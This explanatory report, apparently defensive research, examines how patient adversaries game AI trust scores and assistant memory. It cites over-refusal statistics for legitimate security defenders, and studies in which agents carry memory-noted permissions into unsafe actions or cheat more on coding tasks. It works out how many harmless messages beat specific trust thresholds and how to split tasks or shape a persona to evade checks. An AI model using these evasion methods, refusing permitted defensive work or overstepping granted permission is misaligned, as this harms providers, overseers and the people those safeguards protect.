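# Patient adversaries who build user trust before extracting harmful assistance from AI systems

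## What a patient adversary is and why history matters to an AI system

A patient adversary is a user of an AI system who intends harm but first behaves harmlessly for a long time to gain trust. The idea only makes sense for systems that give some users more help than others, which some providers now do on purpose. Suppose an account appears to belong to someone who works in computer security. For six months the owner asks a model to review code, explain alerts and tighten server settings. In the seventh month the owner asks for help getting into a company's network and says the company has agreed to a test.

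A professional might well ask for that, since companies hire people to attack their networks, and those people also do routine security work. An adversary who had spent six months preparing the request could ask for it in the same words. Until that day the two accounts can look alike, so a provider that treats a clean record as a reason to help will help both. The provider could ignore the record, but that has drawbacks too.

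### Why providers treat users differently

A guardrail is any mechanism that determines whether an AI system answers a request, limits its answer or refuses. It may be trained into the model or run as a separate program that reads the messages. The simplest kind applies the same rule to a request no matter who sends it.

Many requests are dual-use, meaning the same words can serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be a defender's routine check or the first step of a break-in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced wider access for vetted security users, has a nearly identical example. In biology, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use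 Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) asks whether a model should explain which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and points out that the answer depends on who wants to know and why. A system that sees only the text can't find that out, so it ends up refusing some people with good reasons and helping some with bad ones.

Refusing everybody especially hurts defenders, because they have to discuss attacks to stop them. Campbell, Kale and colleagues measured this in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), using 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, but three models refused, deflected or watered down 12.2% of them. The figure rose to 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, which is among the most defensive kinds of security work. The models date from 2024, so the exact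 rates are a poor guide to current ones.

The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the writer was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of prompts that didn't. When the researchers reworded the prompts to drop the claim, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers, who make them too. If so, the refusals had some basis, because anyone can type such a claim, which makes it weak evidence of authorisation.

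The problem with saying yes to everyone is a different asymmetry. In Linder and colleagues' account, a model's defensive value builds up across many legitimate users, while the danger is concentrated in a few capable attackers, and a small fraction of attacks causes most of the damage. A permissive rule can therefore be bad overall even if it is right for nearly every user.

They propose judging a request by its technical content and ignoring its stated purpose. They weigh how much of an attack the response would carry out, how bad the attack would be, how much expertise the response supplies, what defenders gain, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Building trust first would not help an attacker against a guardrail that used only these criteria, because it would ignore the user's history. But it would also have to give the same answer to everyone who sends the same request,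 and for borderline requests any single answer is wrong for some users.

An adaptive guardrail varies its strictness according to who is asking as well as what they ask. In *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Hu, Dong and Huang (2024) imagine a police officer who needs information about how criminals work but is refused every time, whatever credentials the officer shows. They propose giving each user a trust score based on the user's record or credentials. The system would answer a sensitive request only if the user's score is at or above a threshold.

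Tiered access is a coarser arrangement, in which the provider gives verified users capabilities it withholds from others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a review that checks users' identity and trustworthiness and might require a written statement of intended use. Wybitul would refuse grey-zone requests by default and allow them category by category as users prove their credentials, such as a biosafety certificate. This might add little friction, since Wybitul estimates that even a clumsy system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

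How well a detector can work depends on how rare adversaries are. The base rate here is the share of users who are adversaries, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless users or messages that a detector wrongly flags. For example, if a hypothetical provider has a million users and 100 of them are adversaries, a detector that catches 90 of the adversaries and has a false-positive rate of 1% will also flag 9,999 harmless users. More than 99% of the users it flags will then be harmless.

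Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse is rare in the world but common in the datasets researchers build to study it. Because a provider can tolerate blocking only a small share of its harmless traffic, the paper reports how much misuse a monitor catches while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of harmless transcripts. That limit is reasonable for research, but a 10% rate applied to the invented provider's users would mean accusing about 100,000 innocent people.

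A clean record is appealing because it seems like an easy way to clear people of suspicion. On average it probably works, since most accounts with six months without incident are what they seem to be. A patient adversary relies on a clean record being a good sign for almost everyone else.

### Three ways a trusted account becomes hostile

Organisations that guard secrets have had this problem for much longer than AI companies. *Reducing Insider Risk*, guidance from what was then Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), defines an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Some insiders join an organisation in order to do this, while others are triggered to act during their employment. AI users can include both kinds, and the person behind an online account can also change.

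An **infiltrator** seeks a trusted position in order to abuse it. This is the patient adversary in the strict sense, and there are documented cases in both espionage and open-source software. In the account's record, an infiltrator would look like one person throughout, with the same devices, working hours and writing style, and only the request would change. Earlier work made up of generic tasks that never added up to a real project could expose a lazy infiltrator, but one who had a real security job and used the model for it would leave no such sign.

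A **turned insider** earned trust in good faith and decided to do harm later. Here the six months of harmless work were honest, so a provider that trusted them made no mistake at the time. Sometimes another person causes the change. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) counts 157 insiders, 14.0% of its cases, whom outsiders had recruited or induced. The record would again show one person, perhaps with a drift from some date onwards into new subjects or odd hours. It might also show no drift, because whatever changed the person's mind happened where the provider can't see it. A check at sign-up could not have helped, because the person did not yet intend any harm.

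**Account takeover** is when someone else gains control of a trusted account through theft, sale or sharing. Taking over AI accounts has become a trade. Zorz reported in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026) that Anthropic began signing users out of Claude in August 2026 after malware had copied their login sessions. Two-factor authentication had not protected these users because it only checks them when they log in. After login, the site gives the browser a small file that keeps the user signed in, and the site treats anyone who presents a copy of that file as the account's owner.

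*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The data included thousands of session tokens that still worked for large technology and AI providers. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) also reports underground markets for AI credentials. In some of those cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has named illegal resellers of model access as one reason AI-assisted attacks have become cheap, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

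Most buyers in this trade seem to want a low price. Kirk found sellers offering access at 70% to 90% below the normal subscription price, and a buyer who wants cheap tokens has no particular use for the previous owner's reputation. But the reputation still comes with the account, so a thief or buyer with worse plans gets the trust that a patient adversary would spend six months building.

An account takeover should appear in the user's history as a sudden change between sessions, such as a new device or network, another language, or a jump in volume. Kirk recommends monitoring sessions for such changes. Thieves know this and disguise their connections, so the absence of a visible change proves little. Account sharing is even harder to detect, because the history contains both people's habits throughout and the rightful owner can vouch for all of it.

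These differences affect which defences work. Asking users to prove their identity again might expose a thief, but an infiltrator using their real name would pass every time.

### Patience, pressure and splitting

Two other ways of getting harmful help from a model can look like patience, because they too involve more than one message.

A patient adversary differs from a user who applies pressure within a single conversation. That user argues, rephrases, or moves in small steps towards something the model would have refused at the start, and relies on momentum that is normally lost when a new conversation begins. A patient adversary works over weeks or months and across many conversations, which only helps if the system carries something over from one to the next. If the model had no memory of earlier conversations and the provider kept no records, six months of good behaviour would gain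 the adversary nothing.

The other is splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this separately from conversational pressure, using biology questions chosen because safety-trained models refused them. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the whole questions and 48.3% of the parts. The researchers also cite the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT questions beforehand, but the ones they quote were factual, and none was about how to build a bomb. A guardrail that judges one message or one conversation at a time has very little evidence of harm in such a case.

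Splitting a harmful request into harmless parts requires no trust. It can work from a new account on its first day, because the system would answer each part for a stranger. A patient adversary's early requests, by contrast, contribute nothing to the eventual harm and are made only to build a record of harmless use. The final request may be openly sensitive.

Detection therefore faces two different problems, splitting and pure patience. Brown and colleagues argue for what they call stateful defences, which combine evidence from many separate conversations with one user. This is clearly the right approach to splitting, because the parts reveal more together than they do separately. It may not help against pure patience, because the months before the final request contain no evidence of harm to combine. A monitor that averaged over those months would rate the user as less suspicious as they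 accumulated.

The two methods also differ in how they use accounts. An attacker who splits a task has a reason to spread the parts over several accounts, so that no single record holds them all, while one who is building trust has to keep using the same account because the trust is tied to it.

An adversary could still combine them by earning trust first and then spreading the parts of a harmful task through continuing ordinary work. Trust would make the system more willing to answer each part, and the ordinary work would hide the connection between them. Pramod and colleagues built a small version of this concealment into their benchmark. Their harmful tasks have between three and thirteen parts, with a median of seven. In one set of transcripts, each gap between parts had a 50% chance of containing an unrelated harmless request, because earlier research had found that such mixing makes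 the harmful sequence harder to recognise. Each transcript is a single conversation, but in a busy professional's work history, seven parts could be scattered among thousands of other requests. The disadvantage for the attacker is that all the evidence is then under one name, where a monitor able to pick out the relevant requests could find it.

### Where the trust comes from

An AI system can come to trust a user through scored history, remembered context or credentials. Hu and colleagues compute one figure from the user's past interactions with the model and another from what outside authorities vouch for, then add the two. The first figure, scored history, requires no documents, and anyone willing to behave well for long enough can build it.

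Remembered context can influence an assistant even without a numerical score. If an assistant keeps notes on earlier conversations, or can reread them, it sees each new request alongside everything the user has previously said about their job and projects. Wybitul objects that the context a system infers from chat history comes entirely from the user, and an adversary can easily make it up.

Credentials, such as a checked identity document or an employer's confirmation, are harder to invent. But *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse dangerous biology requests, notes that people share or spoof credentials, and that identity is easier to verify than intent. The account in the opening example could have a high score, an assistant that remembers a sensible colleague, and a verified employer, and anyone who stole its login session would have all three kinds of trust from the start.

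## How a trust score turns good behaviour into wider access

Trust based on a scored history is the easiest kind to analyse, because Hu and colleagues at the University of Liverpool published the arithmetic. Their paper, released in August 2024 and revised in June 2025, describes a research system with two parts. One computes a trust score for each user. The other uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant text and gives it to the model along with the user's request, so that the guardrail can apply guidance the model never saw in training. A patient adversary is mostly interested in the trust score, because it turns months of good behaviour into a number.

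### From a record to a decision

The access rule only compares the user's score with a threshold. Hu and colleagues use thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95 in a demonstration based on a question about bomb-making.

The paper uses "direct interaction trust" for the part of the score that comes from the user's own messages and "third-party verification" for the part based on credentials. The credentials have a weight of 1 when a top authority backs them and 0 when the authority ranks low. The weight is also 0 when the user's average record is poor, so good credentials can't make up for a bad history.

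When a weak authority is given no weight, the user's credentials drop out of the sum and history alone sets the score. A user with a worthless certificate can therefore still reach the threshold by sending enough harmless messages. An operator could prevent this by capping the score of anyone without a strong authority behind them, but the cap would also shut out students and independent researchers, who are among the people an adaptive guardrail is supposed to help.

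Direct interaction trust starts from two counts, one of the user's safe messages and one of the unsafe ones. (Something has to sort the messages first, and a lot depends on how well it does so.) The basic method for turning two such counts into a number is much older than language models. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed it for online markets, where buyers rate sellers they have never met. If someone has a good outcomes and b bad ones on record, the estimated chance that the next outcome will be good is

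(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

A user with no record scores 1/2. A user with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.8. The added 1 and 2 come from assuming that, before any evidence, every rate of good behaviour is equally likely. They affect the score a great deal for the first few outcomes and hardly at all after a few hundred.

The estimate also assumes that each person has some underlying rate of good behaviour and that each outcome is an independent draw at that rate. This is roughly right for a careless seller who botches one parcel in ten, but wrong for a patient adversary, who behaves well every time until they choose to exploit the trust they have built.

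Hu and colleagues add several refinements to the counts. Time decay gives old messages less weight, and a sliding window counts only recent ones. An unsafe multiplier gives harmful messages more weight, and a consistency term rewards steady behaviour. The paper gives no values for the decay rate or the window length, so readers cannot calculate exactly how long a user would need to reach a given score under the full formula.

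### How many messages it takes

Without the refinements, the score for a user who has sent *a* harmless messages and no harmful ones is (*a* + 1)/(*a* + 2). The score reaches 0.80 after 3 messages and 0.95 after 18. Those are the two thresholds in the bomb-making demonstration, so an adversary could meet both with an afternoon of ordinary questions if the refinements were absent.

A user with a clean record needs 1/(1 − T) − 2 messages to reach a threshold T. A threshold of 0.99 takes 98 messages and one of 0.999 takes 998. Somebody who asks ten questions every working day would reach the 0.999 threshold in about five months. The operator can keep raising the threshold, but honest users have to reach it too, and harmless messages take little effort to produce.

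The table gives the number of harmless messages a user needs to reach each threshold under the plain formula. A harmful message on the record raises that number, and raises it much more if the message has a large multiplier. The tenfold weight is only an illustration.

| Threshold | No harmful messages | One harmful message, ordinary weight | One harmful message, tenfold weight |
|---|---|---|---|
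| 0.80 | 3 | 7 | 43 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 37 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 197 | 1,088 |

At ten messages per working day, the security account whose owner behaved well for six months would hold about 1,300 harmless messages and have a plain score above 0.999. The system could then record 67 harmful messages at ordinary weight, or 6 at tenfold weight, before the score fell below 0.95. Harmless messages after the eighteenth therefore still help the user, because they increase the number of later offences the system can record before the score falls below that level.

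The refinements can raise or lower these figures. If the sliding window held fewer than 18 messages, the plain count could never reach 0.95. Time decay also lowers the total, by an amount that depends on the rate, but it takes less from people who send their messages close together. Someone who sends 18 in one afternoon loses almost nothing to decay by the evening, while a professional who consults the model once a week is always losing some of the trust they earned.

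The consistency term works in the user's favour and can push the result of the full formula above 1. Even a small term can do this after 18 clean messages, when the plain score is only 0.05 short of 1. A number above 1 can't be a probability, and a user with such a score would pass any threshold between 0 and 1. A careful programmer would probably cap the score at 1, which would fix the arithmetic. The term would still suit this threat poorly, because few users are as consistent as an adversary who is trying to look harmless.

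### What online markets already knew

People exploited reputation scores long before anyone proposed them for language models. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through at the last moment. Two of the men had obtained good ratings beforehand by praising each other and making honest sales. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset its owner can cash in through one highly profitable fraudulent transaction.

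Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, describe one version of this, which they call "value imbalance". If a system gives every review the same weight, a seller can be honest in small sales and use the resulting reputation to cheat in very large ones. They expected the beta reputation system to have this weakness. To test whether such attacks worked, they simulated a market in which 250 sellers following a cheating strategy competed with 250 honest sellers and 250 who cheated at random. Buyers always reported their experiences truthfully, which gave the reputation systems the best possible conditions.

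The attacks succeeded against a number of published systems, and the cheats didn't need to know which system they were facing, or even what general kind it was. That should worry a provider who hopes to protect a trust score by keeping the formula and threshold secret, because an adversary who behaves well for longer than seems necessary doesn't need to know either.

To partly remedy value imbalance, Jøsang and Ismail had suggested giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that many trivial ones can't dominate the rating. The Liverpool count of harmless messages has no such weighting, so a safe request to shorten an email adds as much as a safe request to analyse malware. If the trivial request counted for a tenth as much, a user who sent nothing else would need 180 messages to reach a score of 0.95 instead of 18.

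However, it isn't obvious how to apply the remedy to an AI system. The counterpart of an expensive sale would be a sensitive request that turned out to be harmless. The system will answer many such requests only for users who are already trusted, so the most informative evidence would be hardest to get from the users the provider knows least about. The provider also rarely finds out what someone did with an answer, whereas a buyer usually finds out whether the parcel arrived.

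Kerr and Cohen describe two further weaknesses that apply to AI trust scores with little change. The first is that a seller who plans to leave the market no longer needs a good reputation, and so can cheat as much as possible before leaving. Kerr and Cohen say this problem affects most reputation systems and is extremely difficult to combat. A user who wants one dangerous answer is in the same position, because they won't need a good trust score once they have the answer.

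A cheat with a bad reputation can also open a new account. In the plain formula, a new account starts at 0.5, which is higher than the score of any account with more harmful messages than harmless ones. However large the unsafe multiplier is, it can only make the old account worthless, and a new one can reach 0.95 after 18 harmless messages. The punishment is serious only if the provider ties accounts to people, so that a banned user can't easily come back. A score based on history therefore relies on identity checks even when credentials don't count towards it.

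### What the Liverpool experiments tested

Hu and colleagues tested their system on 520 harmful prompts and 3,000 safe ones, using synthetic profiles instead of real users. The system gave high-trust users access for 97.53% of questions in their own domain and 0.83% of questions outside it.

The second figure is encouraging because it means that trust in one field did not carry over into others. A user whom the system trusted on criminal methods, for example, would get very little help with dangerous chemistry. An infiltrator would have to choose a field in advance, and would gain little from an account that someone else had used to build trust in a different field.

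The first figure means that the guardrail seldom obstructs users with high trust scores. The test can't show whether those users deserve their scores, because the researchers assigned each profile its trust level. An infiltrator who had reached a high score would count as a high-trust user, and the 97.53% would measure how much help the infiltrator gets.

The paper also includes an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove parts of a system to see how much each contributes. This helps them decide whether a component is worth its complexity, but it can't reveal a weakness to long, clean histories unless some of the test users have them.

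Hu and colleagues consider a user who feigns good behaviour, whom they call a "wolf in sheep's clothing", and say their design withstands such a user. Their evidence is a simulation of a low-authority user who mixes sensitive queries with harmless ones. They assume that attackers have short histories.

The design plausibly works under those conditions. The sensitive queries arrive early, and the system recognises some of them. The unsafe multiplier then holds the score down before the harmless queries can raise it much. With only 18 harmless messages on record, a single harmful one at ordinary weight lowers the plain score from 0.95 to 0.90.

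*Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey, describes the on-off attack, in which someone behaves honestly most of the time to build trust and misbehaves in between. An attacker who alternates n good actions with m bad ones is carrying out an nG-mB attack. The simulation's short histories, which mix sensitive and harmless queries, have a small n. It doesn't cover a patient adversary, who might have an n of 1,300 and an m of 1.

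A test that assumes attackers have short account histories leaves out the users who would be hardest to stop. Patient adversaries build up long histories before seeking harmful help, and a thief who takes over a professional's account gets that professional's history with it. The assumption may well be true of most attackers, because opening an account and trying immediately is easier than waiting, and someone the system refuses can open another account.

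Kerr and Cohen complained about this habit in 2009. They said designers often tested trust systems against simulated agents that either behaved consistently or cheated at random, with each step independent of the last. Few designers checked whether someone trying to defeat the system could do so. The Liverpool wolf is a better opponent than a random cheat because it disguises itself, but it doesn't wait before attacking.

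A direct test would be simple to build. The researchers could give simulated users clean records of 10, 100 and 1,000 messages, have each user send one harmful request, and report how often the system answered. Ideally, the test would include both openly harmful requests and requests that a professional might also send. For the second kind, the plain formula already predicts that any record of 18 or more messages would meet the 0.95 threshold, and that longer records would only widen the margin.

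### Why the first harmful request meets the old score

The score falls only after the system recognises a request as harmful, so it judges the first harmful request by the score the user earned with harmless messages.

One of the formulas for interaction trust counts the current message along with the earlier ones, so a request that the system immediately recognises as harmful could lower the score that decides whether the user gets an answer. By the plain count, a user with 18 harmless messages would fall below 0.95 and be refused, while one with 37 or more would stay at or above 0.95 unless the multiplier gave the harmful message more weight. A harmful request that the system did not recognise would count as another safe message and raise the score slightly.

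The unrecognised request matters most here because dual-use requests are the reason for having a score. If a detector could reliably tell the adversary's request from the professional's, the guardrail could refuse the first and answer the second without a score. The score is therefore most useful for the requests that are least likely to lower it.

Markets have a milder form of this problem, which Kerr and Cohen call reputation lag. A seller who takes payment and ships nothing can go on cheating until the buyers notice and complain, which took 14 days in Kerr and Cohen's simulation. Sirur and Muller, in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, found by simulation that attackers clearly do better in systems with a lag than without one.

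An AI provider's lag can be much longer because an adversary who gets a harmful answer, unlike a cheated buyer, has no reason to complain. Any victims may never learn that a model was involved. Unless a later review finds the exchange, it stays in the record as good behaviour and counts in favour of the user's next request.

### The safeguards in the design

Hu and colleagues' system uses re-verification as well as a trust score. It requires re-verification after every ten high-risk interactions, so users who keep making high-risk requests have to keep re-earning the system's trust. Counting high-risk interactions is better than counting days because it puts the checks where the danger is and doesn't interrupt someone who only wants help with emails.

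An allowance of ten is generous, though, because an adversary who needs a single answer would have it before the first check. An adversary who splits a task might also finish before then, since the median task in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark has seven parts, which would fit within the allowance even if the system classed them all as high-risk. An operator could lower the number for the most dangerous subjects, but this would interrupt honest specialists more often.

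The design also provides for re-validating credentials and periodically resetting trust. After a reset, an account that somebody built up years ago and then abandoned or sold would no longer give anyone wider access by itself. Resets also limit how much credit a user can store. A six-month record that could absorb 67 harmful messages before a reset would absorb none after it.

How much a reset hinders an adversary depends on how quickly trust grows back. If 18 harmless messages are enough to reach a score of 0.95, an adversary whose score is reset every month needs only 18 such messages a month to regain it, which is fewer than most honest users send anyway. Slower growth would force the adversary to do more after each reset, but it would also leave legitimate specialists without access for longer each time. The speed of growth therefore matters at least as much as how often the operator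 resets the score, and under the plain formula trust grows back very quickly.

The strongest safeguard in Hu and colleagues' paper is a "zero-trust zone" for catastrophic topics, where a human has to authorise access regardless of the user's trust score. No number of harmless messages is enough to gain access, so patient adversaries lose their advantage on these topics. Unlike a formula, the reviewer can also ask which project the request belongs to and who else can confirm it.

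Human review is slow and expensive, which is presumably why the design reserves it for catastrophic topics and lets the score decide the many requests of intermediate risk. Even on catastrophic topics, a request only reaches a reviewer if the system recognises it, which is difficult when the user has split the task into parts that look ordinary. And if the reviewer sees the user's history, six months of sensible questions may raise the reviewer's trust as much as they raise the score. An operator could reduce the history's influence by having the reviewer decide on the credentials and the stated purpose before looking at the record.

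## How remembered conversations make a model refuse less

Six months of sensible questions can sway an assistant with long-term memory much as they might sway a human reviewer, even if nobody computes a trust score. Long-term memory is information carried from one conversation into later ones. Companies added it so that people wouldn't have to repeat themselves, not to control access. But the model reads these memories before it answers, and a few notes that suggest the user is harmless can make a harmful request look harmless too.

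### From an old conversation to a new answer

The assistant first has to store something about the user. ChatGPT's original memory feature, launched in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as a user asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, introduced in 2025 and since improved, that builds a picture of the user from many conversations without being asked. Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the user's "role, projects, and professional context" among the things Claude remembers. The security account in the opening example would therefore probably gain a note about its owner working in security, even if the owner did nothing to get one.

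Next, software selects which stored notes to retrieve. Some assistants include every note in every new conversation. Others retrieve only the notes closest in meaning to the new request. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response.

The software then adds the chosen notes to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes an answer. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the simplest version as

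p = [M ∥ q]

where M is the set of notes, q is the new request and ∥ means that the software joins the two. The model itself is the same as before, with the same safety training. It just has more to go on when it works out what the request means.

The model trusts known professionals more as a side effect of using context, which is usually the right thing to do, without any instruction to give them more help. This trust is harder to control than an explicit score because developers have no threshold to raise and no number that falls after a harmful request. Users can also correct the notes or add to them. Anthropic never saves a user's criminal history to memory. This protects privacy, but it also makes Claude's memory more likely to hold reasons to trust someone than reasons not to.

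### The same requests with and without memory

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* using the PS-Bench benchmark. They used ten fictional users with harmless chat histories, spread over many sessions, about topics such as hobbies, work and future plans. Five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) each stored the histories differently and retrieved three memories for each new request.

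The researchers then sent 750 harmful requests, mostly from existing safety tests, to five models with and without the memories. The requests fell into eight categories, including self-harm, abuse, and medical and financial wrongdoing. An automatic judge counted a response as harmful if it accepted the request's premise and gave details someone could act on. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160 responses.

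| Model | Harmful responses without memory | Harmful responses with memory, across the five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Memory raised the average rate of harmful responses in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The smallest relative increase was 15.8% (3.7 percentage points), for GPT-4o mini with Mem0, and the largest was 243.7% (21.9 percentage points), for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent. Even in the worst case, about 70% of the responses were not harmful.

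The size of the increase also depended on the design of the memory system. Mem0, which stores fairly abstract memories, produced the smallest increase for four of the five models.

Some of the requests are mild, such as how to get somebody fired or why the president is so stupid. None of the eight categories covers cyberattacks or biological weapons, the subjects where a patient adversary would most need trust. Guo and colleagues also report one result on AdvBench, a separate set of malicious requests, where the memories of a single user raised the harmful rate fourfold, from a very low 1.4% to 5.8%.

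### How a harmless memory excuses a harmful request

Guo and colleagues call the cause "intent legitimation". The model infers from harmless facts about a user that their purpose is harmless, and then treats a harmful request as justified. This can happen even when all the facts are true and nobody has tampered with the memory or argued with the model.

The researchers looked for this effect inside Qwen3-8B by comparing the numbers it computes while reading different requests. Clearly malicious and clearly harmless requests lay at opposite ends of one direction in those numbers. Harmful test requests sat near the malicious end when the model read them alone, and moved towards the harmless end when it read them with memories. This fits the explanation, but it comes from one small model and doesn't establish that the shift caused the harmful answers.

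Guo and colleagues also tested which memories increase harmful responses. They kept the harmful requests the same but wrote extra conversations that gave some users a recurring concern: irritability, depression, disease, money trouble or loneliness. Harmful responses increased mainly in the categories that matched the added concern, and stayed level or fell in the others. The researchers conclude that the match in topic, rather than the amount of memory, triggers the effect.

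The paper's appendix complicates this finding. When the number of memories LDAgent retrieved for GPT-4o mini increased from one to ten, the harmful rate rose from 25.1% to 31.2%. With MemOS, it rose from 26.4% to 31.9%. The most likely explanation for both results is that a large store of unrelated conversation does little because the search rarely retrieves it, while each additional memory that does reach the model adds some risk. Including a written profile of the user also raised the rate, to 33.6% for LDAgent and 35.4% for MemOS, compared with 28.1% and 28.7% with three memories and no profile.

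One of the paper's examples doesn't fit the topic explanation well. A user asked for help removing identifying marks from metal, framing the request as a question about pottery equipment. GPT-4o mini refused when it had no memory, but began to help when it had memories of hiking, cycling and camping, which have little to do with pottery or metal. A general impression that the user was a pleasant, outdoorsy person may have been enough to change the model's response.

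### What a professional persona might gain

A patient adversary can choose what the assistant remembers. For someone planning to ask for help breaking into a network, six months of code reviews and security alerts would match the topic much better than six months of recipes. They might not need six months, since PS-Bench retrieved only three memories at a time and its themed histories added only five conversations per user. If a provider made people wait before trusting their accounts, a trust score based on history would rise more slowly, but a few relevant memories could influence the model long before the wait ended.

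The closest test of a consistent persona is a harder part of PS-Bench, with 1,986 harmful requests written to suit each user's life. Without memory, Qwen3-235B gave harmful responses to 11.4% of them, about the same as for the standard requests. With MemOS, the rate was 29.3%, compared with 23.2% for the standard requests. For this model, fitting the request to the persona raised the rate only when the assistant remembered the persona. The result for GPT-4o mini is less clear, because the fitted requests drew more harmful responses than the standard ones even without memory.

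Guo and colleagues argue that when an assistant remembers a user's career in chemistry or securities, harmful requests could look like part of the user's job. They also describe a feedback loop in which the assistant stores a permissive answer, retrieves it later and becomes more permissive still. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper tests neither. With Qwen3-235B and MemOS, the user with the highest harmful rate (40.8%) was a bereaved woman who relied on the assistant for emotional support. The user with the lowest (15.9%) talked mostly about daily routine. So the paper has better evidence that emotional closeness makes a model refuse less than that professional standing does.

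A professional persona may not always work, however. Campbell and colleagues found that models often refused legitimate security defenders, and traced many of these refusals to vocabulary. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of comparable prompts without them, and explicit authorisation did not remove the difference. Someone posing as a security professional would use many of these words.

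Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, found the opposite effect from PS-Bench. The study used 176 tasks for AI agents, models that act through software tools. Some prompts began with a short biography of a project coordinator who liked films and occasional travel. The biography generally made the models refuse more and complete less of the harmful work. The models also did worse on harmless tasks, where GPT-5.2's average score dropped from 62.3% to 55.7%.

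DeepSeek-V3.2 moved in opposite directions in the two studies, so newer models can't be the whole explanation. The results may differ because of what the models knew about the user. Yildirim's biography was generic and unrelated to the harmful tasks, so it gave the models no reason to think the tasks were legitimate. It was also just a few sentences in the prompt, whereas PS-Bench drew its memories from whole conversations. Giving the same models either a generic biography or a long professional history would help settle this, especially if the final requests were ones a real professional might send.

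### Trust that spreads to other subjects

Hu and colleagues' trust score kept trust earned in one field from giving a user access to others. A model's memory has no such boundary unless someone builds one. PersistBench tests how well models keep subjects apart by giving them a set of memories and a question to which some of the memories are irrelevant. Across 18 models, memories inappropriately affected the answer in a median of 53% of these cases, with rates of 4% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

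Those rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find cases that provoked failures and counted a model as failing if any of three attempts went wrong. The failures weren't necessarily dangerous either, since an answer could fail by including an irrelevant personal detail. A separate part of the benchmark is more relevant to users who adopt a professional persona. When memories presented the user as an expert, models wrongly deferred to that expertise in 92% of cases on average.

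Tests on models from later in 2026 suggest that the underlying problem persists. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6 and several Claude models, including Fable 5. In one experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent wrote itself a note. In a new session, it faced a simulated task with much higher stakes, where it should have checked before acting.

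Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The wording of the notes was part of the cause, since 93% of the 599 notes that the researchers assessed gave broader permission than the user had. Agents that received the original transcript instead of a note also became less careful, though usually by a smaller amount.

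In this experiment, permission given for trivial work carried over to serious work, much like the value imbalance that Kerr and Cohen described in online markets. The experiment has no adversary and doesn't measure whether models refuse harmful requests. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a test of cheating on coding tasks, notes from legitimate repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's rose only from 18% to 19%.

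Memory's influence can also be hard to see. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) stored insecure coding habits in the memories of ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok. The share of the models' code that was vulnerable rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, but ChatGPT mentioned its memory in only 2.3% of cases and Gemini in 10.3%. If the same is true when memory weakens a refusal, a reviewer who sees only the request and the answer won't know why the model helped.

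### Making memory less persuasive

Guo and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. Before the model answers, a separate check picks out any memories that might make the request seem legitimate. The system then adds a short reminder that the model must not use personal information to excuse harmful requests. It leaves the memories in place, so the assistant can still use them for other purposes.

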